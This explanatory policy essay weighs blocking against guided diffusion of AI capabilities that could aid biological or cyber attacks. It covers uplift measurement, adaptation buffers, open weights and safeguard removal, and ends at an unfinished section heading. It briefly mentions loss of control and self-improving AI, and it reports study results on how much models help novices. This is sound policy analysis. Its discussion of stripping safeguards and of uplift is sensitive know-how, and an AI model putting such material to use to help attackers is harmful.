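# Biological and cyber misuse of advanced AI, and whether to block or guide the spread of the technology

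## What the risks are, and what blocking and guided diffusion mean

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Two forms, biological attacks and cyberattacks, could do damage on a very large scale. In a biological attack, someone releases a pathogen or toxin to cause disease or death. In a cyberattack, someone breaks into computer systems to steal from them, disable them or destroy what they hold. Advanced AI could make both easier and help a few people do great harm, so governments and AI companies face a choice between trying to prevent access to the dangerous capabilities and trying to steer it.

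Blocking means keeping a capability from most people and organisations indefinitely. It is usually called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy. The alternative, guided diffusion, is based on the expectation that the capability will spread anyway. It means letting this happen while steering who gets the capability first, when, and with which safeguards and defences. Safeguards are measures a developer uses to limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filtering its answers, monitoring what users do, and banning accounts.

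The choice between blocking and guiding diffusion is hard because most of the capabilities in question are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate purposes as well as harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is as useful to the bank's engineers as to a thief, and a model that is good at virology can help people make vaccines.

Much of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), defines them by what they can do, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so which models count changes as the technology improves. Its definition also includes agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The report ranks misuse and crime among the most pressing risks of frontier AI.

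### How AI could help an attacker

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A mistake that an intruder could abuse is a vulnerability, a working way to abuse it is an exploit, and the change that fixes it is a patch. Finding vulnerabilities used to take rare skill and a lot of patience. AI models can now do much of that work, and can also write attack code. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations. They were less sure that AI had made attacks more frequent or severe, since better detection would also raise the recorded numbers.

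In biology, the help comes from two kinds of software. General chatbots and agents run on large language models, which learn mostly from text. They can explain published science, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and propose new proteins or other biological parts. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated the two because they change the threat in different ways. A chatbot mostly makes existing knowledge easier to get and use, so more people could attempt an attack with some chance of success. A design tool mostly helps experts, and the fear is that they could use it to create a pathogen more harmful than anything found in nature. Sandbrink argued that the two together could raise the worst possible harm and bring it within many people's reach.

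This matters for control as well as risk. When Sandbrink wrote, a few rich companies made the leading language models and could decide who used them, while academics and small teams published most design tools openly. Since then, several developers have published strong language models that anyone can download. Agents can also now operate specialised biological tools from instructions in ordinary language, which lets inexperienced people use software that used to need an expert. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

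### Who might attack

Lone individuals, organised groups and states want different things, and different things hold them back.

The main protection against attacks by individuals so far may have been that few people have both the ability and the motive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Someone with the skill to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the US biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give people with the motive an expert's ability.

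Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection to this. Most disturbed people may be unable to manage months of careful work, even with an AI guiding them, and they may not want a weapon that could infect them and can't be aimed at particular victims. He thinks these obstacles are flimsy protection. It seems prudent to agree, but this is a judgement about psychology, and testing what AI models know won't settle it.

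Organised groups have more patience and money, but they have lacked skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, yet its biological programme failed even though a trained virologist led it. Sandbrink attributes this failure largely to gaps in practical knowledge. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who had to learn about biological weapons as he went. If expert advice on demand helps anyone, it probably helps groups like these.

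States can hire experts, but their secret weapons programmes ran into other trouble, such as coordinating large teams without being discovered. AI may appeal to them because it could improve designs or allow smaller teams that are easier to hide. In cyberspace, states already have skilled operators, so AI mostly adds speed and scale. The bigger change may be among non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection by US and Chinese experts, Chan warns that abilities once limited to large states and sophisticated militaries may now be open to small groups of non-experts. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in that collection, adds that the line between state and non-state actors is blurry anyway, because models, data, tools and people constantly move across it. An agreement that binds only governments would miss much of that movement.

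### Where biology and cyber differ

People discuss the two threats together because the same general models could help with both, and because both have required expertise that few people have. Inspectors also have little to look for in either case. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and that AI has no equivalent. Laboratories and computers are also much harder to spot than enrichment plants.

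A cyberattack can consist entirely of information. Once an exploit works, an attacker can copy it for free and use it on thousands of machines. Defenders have the same advantage, since the software's maker can send one patch to every customer at once. But many organisations install patches late, and Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences.

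Biological work is physical and requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a sceptical article about early chatbots, holds that skill is a greater barrier than materials. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, and researchers learn to cope with this through long trial and error. The article also stresses that biological attacks have been extremely rare. Its low opinion of AI is now out of date, but its argument about skill doesn't depend on that opinion. Amodei counters that a model can work like technical support, helping someone through each problem over weeks or months. Experiments are needed to find out how far such advice can replace practice.

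If a biological attack does succeed, the attacker gains a large advantage. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require large numbers of people to organise quickly. Computer worms also spread by themselves and have done billions of dollars of damage, but an engineer can disconnect an infected machine or restore it from a backup, whereas nobody can protect a whole population from a pathogen overnight.

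All this affects the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Amodei expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological attacks could, and sees at least some hope that cyber defence can keep pace. He is more pessimistic about biology. But biology involves physical steps where defenders can intervene. In synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA to order check the orders and customers for signs of danger. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. It is an example of resilience, which is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attacker has.

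### From full prohibition to open weights

Blocking and guiding each cover several policies. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open, with several kinds of staged and online access in between. Those are decisions for a developer. Adding the things that only a government can do, and grouping some of the levels, gives a range like this:

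| Option | Who can use the capability | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Full prohibition | Nobody, or almost nobody | A ban on developing a particular capability |
| Licensing | Those whom a government approves | Official permission before each release |
| Delayed release | The developer and its testers now, others later | A new model stays private for some months |
| Trusted access | Vetted users | AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's protein design tool, which only selected researchers can use |
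| Filtered public access | Everyone, except for certain uses | Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 with filters against help with weapons |
| Open weights | Anyone, for any purpose | Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 |

Unlike the other rows, the last describes something nobody can undo. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training that determine what it produces. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private and lets people use the model over the internet can watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten its filters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the established term for this, structured access. Even then, other developers can copy some of the model's capability by training their own models on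 its answers, a technique called distillation.

Developers and governments can also combine these options. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged releases in which outside auditors get a model before the public does, so that they can find problems early enough to fix them. Anthropic aimed the protections on Claude Opus 4 narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left other uses open to ordinary customers. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models for cyber, biological and other risks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

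Blocking occupies the upper part of the table and guiding most of the middle, but some measures can be either, depending on what the government intends. Suppose a government holds back a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If it intends to renew the ban for as long as the model is dangerous, that is blocking. If it holds the model back for six months so that hospitals and power companies can use it to repair their systems, that is guiding. Licensing is likewise blocking if officials mean to refuse permission permanently, and guiding if they mean to set conditions for release.

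In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner opposes indefinite blocking but supports some delay. She wants societies to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the period after a dangerous capability is known to be coming and before it is widely available, and she accepts limited restrictions that lengthen it. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but it is also about whether restrictions should have an end and how much intrusion is acceptable to maintain them.

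Kapoor and Narayanan assess the same range of policies by how they use government power. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did nothing wrong, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. Voluntary testing before release scores low, while a licensing regime that covers every capable model, with restrictions on open weights, scores high. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) raise the practical concern that controlling how AI spreads gets harder as more developers can build it, and hinders good uses along with bad ones.

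### What uplift means

How much any of this matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet. Suppose 1,000 untrained people attempt a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and 20 (2%) succeed. Another 1,000 similar people attempt it with AI, and 60 (6%) succeed. Dividing 6% by 2% gives a risk ratio of 3, so AI tripled the chance of success, although 94% of the people who used it still failed.

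Amodei writes that models in mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This is a risk ratio, which doesn't give the starting probability. Increases from 0.01% to 0.03% and from 30% to 90% are both triplings. To calculate an expected number of attacks, one would also need to know the chance of success without AI and how many people would try.

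AI could also change the number of people who try. If it triples the chance that each attempt succeeds and doubles the number of attempts because the task looks easier, the expected number of successes goes up sixfold. Sandbrink took this possibility seriously, noting that al-Qaeda began to pursue anthrax in earnest only after US officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism.

Small trials are also a problem because chance can produce a large ratio. If each group had 50 people, and three succeeded with AI and one without, the ratio would again be 3. But if AI made no difference and four of the hundred people succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 60% of the time.

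A model's added risk also depends on what it is compared with. Once a fairly capable model is free to download, the reasonable baseline for the next one is the internet plus that model, so the added risk of each release may look small. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases accumulate. If five releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, the chance ends up about 2.5 times as high.

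Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the choice between blocking and guiding. Controlled experiments measure uplift directly, though usually on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Capability tests show what a model can do under conditions simpler than a real attack. Records of misuse show what attackers have done, but only where companies or investigators noticed. Measurements of how soon cheaper or downloadable models catch up with the frontier indicate how long a delay could last. Past cases are also evidence, from the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software to recent ones such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, where defenders got a powerful model before the public did.

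## The arguments for blocking access and for guiding it

Perhaps the clearest case for blocking comes from Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue for keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious people. Capable AI could let people with little training attempt attacks that now take experts, and some people will want to try. Stopping most attempts isn't enough if a single success could kill thousands or millions.

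Preventing every attack from succeeding is demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each attempt an attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If defenders cut each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still almost 10%.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that defenders' own use of AI will be enough in biology or in critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself and can do great damage before anyone develops a treatment. Infrastructure often runs on software that nobody has patched for years or even decades, whether because the system can't stop for maintenance, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version. AI could let novices search for flaws automatically.

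They would widely spread dual-use technologies that favour defenders, and block only those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Their argument therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which can differ from one capability to the next.

The plan has three pillars: chips, model weights and safeguards. Governments would track advanced AI chips to keep them away from malicious groups. Developers would protect the weights of dangerous models against theft and leaks, and would build in safeguards so that the models people can use won't help with attacks. Each pillar depends on the others. A group that steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and guarding the weights does little good if the group can train an equivalent model on its own chips.

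### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovers this can't keep it secret for long, because others will work it out. Governments can't confiscate all the glass and metal. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

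Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing forbidden things, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary enormously, and they include those of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual".

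A more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But one such team would be enough to threaten civilisation if a year's work could produce a biological agent that kills billions.

Reducing the number of malicious people would lower the risk of devastation less than one might expect. Suppose a million people would use such a technology to kill, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, which has about a 5% chance. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. The same arithmetic applies to a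 ban that only halves the number of people with access to a dangerous model. It might halve the number of smaller attacks and still do little about the worst case.

Bostrom concludes that general protection against dangers of this kind would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks the system might have to be in place before a threat appears, since there could be only hours or days of warning.

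He doesn't recommend building such surveillance, which he says could protect despots and enforce conformity. He offers no overall judgement and treats the hypothesis itself as an open question. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is pushing the world in this direction and warned about relying too much on governance.

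Bostrom's argument makes blocking seem more urgent, but it also casts doubt on whether blocking can work. If one attack could devastate civilisation, leaving the means freely available looks reckless. Yet Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because other people will rediscover the dangerous idea, and restricting materials fails when they are already everywhere. One of his more modest suggestions, which are closer to present policy, is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

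### The case for extraordinary powers

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), connects the choice to a broader disagreement over whether AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the car. Thompson accepts that the economic evidence so far suggests it is. But he points out that cars changed the world without improving themselves, whereas many researchers expect AI to start doing so. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there is a 60% chance of AI improving itself by 2028.

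Thompson argues that if AI is abnormal, the government must create "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products" when those products are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan quote this passage in their reply and read him as supporting such powers, though they note that he is vague about what the restrictions would be.

In 2026 Amodei also called for further measures, writing that transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities he considered a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. This evidence is a strong reason for governments to act, but it doesn't show whether a ban on release would work, or for how long.

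### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Toner accepts the first steps of the argument for blocking, which are that AI may make terrible attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. She rejects the conclusion because of how the cost of AI changes over time.

Training the most advanced AI models keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at the time, which few organisations can afford to build. It can also target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, which more people can afford each year. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a power grid that is vulnerable to this year's best model remains vulnerable when a better one comes out.

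Bernardi and colleagues give an early example of how fast training costs can fall. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If the cost of training a model with a dangerous capability fell at that rate, it would drop from $100 million to $100,000 in six years.

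In AI, Toner writes, something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine nuclear technology developing the same way, with bombs needing less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

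Some controls can still help. Limits on chip exports can't stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they could reduce how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Toner finds them promising for that purpose.

One reply is that the frontier is still what matters, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against weaker ones. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. The argument is least convincing in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very good protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model. A lead is also of little use if AI performance on the task is approaching a ceiling, since others can then catch up almost completely.

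### Using the time

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences. In cybersecurity, she suggests preparing power companies and similar organisations for future attacks, and adding the newest models' abilities to ordinary security software before attackers can use equivalent ones. In biology, her suggestions include screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines or drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

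Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, or researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting which dangerous capabilities are coming, so that work starts sooner. Better prediction doesn't require restricting anyone. Toner thought the warning about models that help novices create known pathogens had already come by early 2025. By that estimate, defenders have since used up more than a year of the buffer.

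She acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Progress may be so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, in which case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". The defences may also be too hard to put in place. Or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

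Her argument also leaves out loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop them. Societies have no experience with machines more capable than humans, though they have long experience with people misusing new tools. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that confident claims about AI's limits will be worthless for the models this produces. If that is right, a strategy that relies on gradual adaptation may not have enough time to work.

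### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues explain adaptation by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Blocking works on the first two stages, while adaptation works on the other three, on the assumption that the capability will be developed and spread.

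A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example through international agreements to find and prosecute the attackers. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and patch the grid's vulnerabilities first. Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. In biology, DNA screening could similarly count as avoidance, protective equipment as defence and treatment as remedy.

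Governments would have to repeatedly identify a risk, choose responses, carry them out, and check whether they work. This can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. Partly for this reason, they recommend staged release, which gives everyone else time to adapt.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the AI model, because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be part of a marketing campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. So they would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. They call the risk of bioweapons "real" but consider it no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and they expect restrictions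 on dangerous materials and equipment to work regardless of how the attacker got the information.

This argument is convincing for phishing, where the request is ordinary and only the purpose is criminal, but less so for the few requests that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make. Refusing those requests inconveniences very few people and at least adds an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that safeguards can slow casual attackers.

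### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan identify extraordinary interventions by three features: they act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did nothing wrong and bypass normal procedure. An emergency order against publishing open-weight models would have all three. The order could still be right, but Kapoor and Narayanan would demand a much stronger justification for it, especially if a less restrictive measure could reduce the same risk.

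They also worry that such powers would keep expanding. A ban on one dangerous model does little if people can download a similar one, so the government would next need authority over open-weight models, and then perhaps over each new release. Other powerful dual-use technologies will follow AI, and each could bring the same demands. They therefore ask supporters of blocking to state their limits in advance, including whether they would require approval for every model or restrict where AI researchers can travel or work.

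They also object that blocking relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Suppose one country relies on a single barrier that stops 99% of attacks, and another relies on three barriers that each stop 80%. If the three work independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all of them, so the two countries are about equally safe. But if the first country's barrier collapses, every attack gets through, whereas if one of the second country's three collapses, 4% do. Real barriers are never fully independent, since an attacker clever enough to get past one may well get past the next.

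Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose three barriers, but all three restrict access to capable AI. If a cheaper training method let a group build its own model on ordinary hardware, the group wouldn't need controlled chips, stolen weights or a way around a company's safeguards. Good backups would still help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, wherever the attackers got their model.

Governments have done little to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way the US government works. Resilience needs new laws, funding, and cooperation among many agencies and local organisations, and decades of added procedure have given many people the power to delay action. Restricting a few AI companies takes only a decision by the executive branch. It is also satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. RAND, a policy research organisation, argues that the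 ability to manage AI risks could become an advantage in competition between nations, a motive that might appeal to governments more.

The explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the case for resilience. A government that can't organise upgrades for its hospitals still won't be able to, even if restrictions are a bad idea. The fair comparison is between blocking and resilience as governments would actually carry them out, and they could do either badly.

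### Building defences first

In 2002, before the debate over chatbots, Bostrom proposed giving defence a head start through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because the order matters. A world that gets a broad-spectrum antiviral drug five years before an easy way to make new viruses is safer than one that gets them in the reverse order.

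In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related approach called d/acc, or defensive acceleration. It emphasises speeding up protective technology, preferably in forms that don't concentrate power. Bernardi and colleagues draw on Buterin when they urge governments to encourage AI companies to provide defensive systems. If the best models find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them, the balance may shift towards defence.

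How well this works depends on whether knowledge about attacks also helps defenders. In software it usually does, because the description of a flaw tells engineers what to repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) contrasts software with nuclear weapons, where the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help protect a city. Some technologies have no cheap and effective defence to accelerate.

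*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason for pessimism about relying on defensive acceleration. Defences alone would prevent catastrophe only if they worked in every relevant area, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. This is a good objection to making defence the whole strategy, but not to building defences that remove some of the risks, which the paper accepts is possible.

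### Will the defences be ready?

The disagreement partly comes down to a comparison of times. Defences are ready before a capability becomes widely available if

**warning time + natural lag + added delay ≥ time the defences take**

Warning time runs from when people know a capability is coming until the first model has it. The natural lag is how long the capability then takes to become widely available if nobody intervenes, and added delay is the extra time gained through restrictions. The adaptation buffer is the sum of all three. The numbers below are illustrative, in months, and are based on the assumption that defenders start work as soon as they get the warning.

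| | Software patching | Biological defences |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 3 | 12 |
| Natural lag | 6 | 12 |
| Added delay | 3 | 3 |
| Total time available | 12 | 27 |
| Time the defences take | 10 | 60 |
| Result | Ready 2 months early | Ready 33 months late |

In the software case, the three-month delay lets defenders finish in time. Without it, they would have nine months for ten months of work. In the biological case, the same delay hardly matters, because defenders have more than twice as much time and still finish almost three years late. To close that gap with restrictions alone, governments would need to hold the capability back for 36 months.

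The conclusion reverses because of how long the defences take, and that time can also vary a lot within each field. Software companies can often write a patch in weeks, but if a hospital's equipment can't accept it, replacing the equipment may take years. In biology, if DNA companies could introduce thorough screening within 18 months, it would be ready well within the 27 months available, even though new vaccines wouldn't. It makes sense to do this calculation for each defence separately and to begin with those that can be ready in time.

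The quantities also affect each other, because a restriction that shuts out defenders as well as attackers can make the defences take longer. In the software example, suppose the restriction that brings the three-month delay also adds five months to the engineers' work, because they can't use the best model to find flaws. The work now takes 15 months, and defenders are worse off than with no restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that training models to be useless at finding bugs would take this tool away from defenders, while determined attackers could train their own models. In biology, Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder scientists trying to fight disease. Trusted access reduces the problem, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses the trusted users.

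### If blocking buys only months

Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. They see this as a reason to put resilience first. Their argument is a strong objection to indefinite blocking but a much weaker one to delay, since a few months were enough in the software example.

Even when the defences won't be ready in time, a delay shortens the period in which people are exposed. Suppose that, once a biological capability has spread, the chance of a successful attack is 2% a year until the defences are complete. If a delay cuts the exposure from 36 months to 33, the total chance falls from about 5.9% to about 5.4%. If an attack would kill a million people, that reduction would save nearly 5,000 lives on average. Whether this justifies the restriction depends on what harm the restriction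 does, including by holding up medical research.

Governments might mistake the delay for the solution. If nobody builds defences in the meantime, the exposure only starts later, possibly with a more capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan compare nonproliferation to a dam and expect the damage to be greater when it breaks.

Their own view of restrictions is somewhat flexible. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless this changed. This view had good precedent, since free programs have for years found software flaws at a scale no human can match, and defenders use them routinely. By 2026, after further progress, they accepted that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

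### If the damage can't be undone

Resilience is a weaker defence against harm that cannot be undone. Engineers can restart a power grid and insurers can compensate a company, but nothing can bring back people who have died in a pandemic. Learning from mistakes is also a poor method when the first mistake kills millions. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that adaptation is harder when a danger can do permanent damage even if it goes unchecked only briefly.

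For such attacks, most of the protection has to come before the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders can already act on each of the practical steps in a biological attack. If an outbreak starts anyway, early detection and protective equipment can limit it. So irreversibility alone doesn't rule out resilience, but it does require very reliable early defences, and the example of the 100 groups shows how hard that is.

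In some cases defences may never be reliable enough. Bostrom says that favouring protective technology can't solve a vulnerability in which attack remains easier than defence even once both are fully developed. If biology turns out to be like this, there is a serious argument for blocking for as long as possible, despite the harm to research and freedom. But if a small group can afford to reproduce a capability, blocking may be hardest to enforce just when it is most needed. This problem leads Bostrom to universal surveillance, and it is also why many people who share his fear disagree with his conclusion.

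### Where the two sides agree

The two sides partly agree. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, and she rejects that goal. But she is open to including each of their three pillars in a broader strategy, and she welcomes the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before equivalent ones become freely available. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want technology that favours defenders to spread widely. Kapoor and Narayanan regard pre-release testing as a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders more time.

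Toner also suspects that some people talk about hackers and terrorists because it sounds more respectable than their main worry, which is losing control of AI. If so, arguing only about misuse hides the real disagreement. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that misuse and loss of control can require opposite policies. Making powerful AI widely available may strengthen society against human attackers but also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Someone who thinks such a system is near therefore has a reason to restrict access, no matter how much patching or screening is done.

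Where misuse is the only concern, the hardest disagreement is about what to do when a delay ends before the defences are ready. Suppose a government has held back a model for six months and a third of the country's hospitals still haven't repaired their systems. Renewing the restriction protects those hospitals temporarily, but it also rewards slow preparation, and repeated renewals would turn the delay into the indefinite blocking that Toner opposes. Letting the restriction expire puts patients at risk, though they had no say in how quickly their hospital acted.

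## Experiments on whether AI helps people do laboratory biology

A government deciding whether to renew a restriction on a model needs to know how much that model would help an attacker. In biology, the cheapest way to find out is to give the model a written test and compare its score with specialists' scores. On several of these tests, models now score well above the specialists.

One of the hardest tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a correct answer must include every true statement and no false ones, so scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only about 26% of six-statement questions right. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according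 to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with an expert average of 22%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model).

As long as models scored below experts on such tests, a company could argue that the models had little to offer an attacker. METR points out that this argument no longer works for most biology tests. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, or may not notice the failure at all. The beginner also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and has to carry out the advice by hand.

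### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what beginners could do with help from language models. Their 57 participants worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months. Each could use AI on some questions and only the internet on others. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, but were new to biology. Most of them did one long computing task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult several mid-2025 models and compare the answers.

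AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones). Beginners with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers as those without it, which is still a large effect.

Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, the beginners scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison probably favors the beginners somewhat, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 33% against the beginners' 25%.

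The models often did better alone than the beginners who used them. On that same molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, almost twice the beginners' score. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, but people who know little about a subject can't easily tell when to overrule a more accurate model.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people without it scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the central scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. The result is also harder to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find the right source, which is less useful to someone who already knows where to look.

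Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. They may be right, but some participants who mentioned no refusals may never have asked for anything a model would refuse.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

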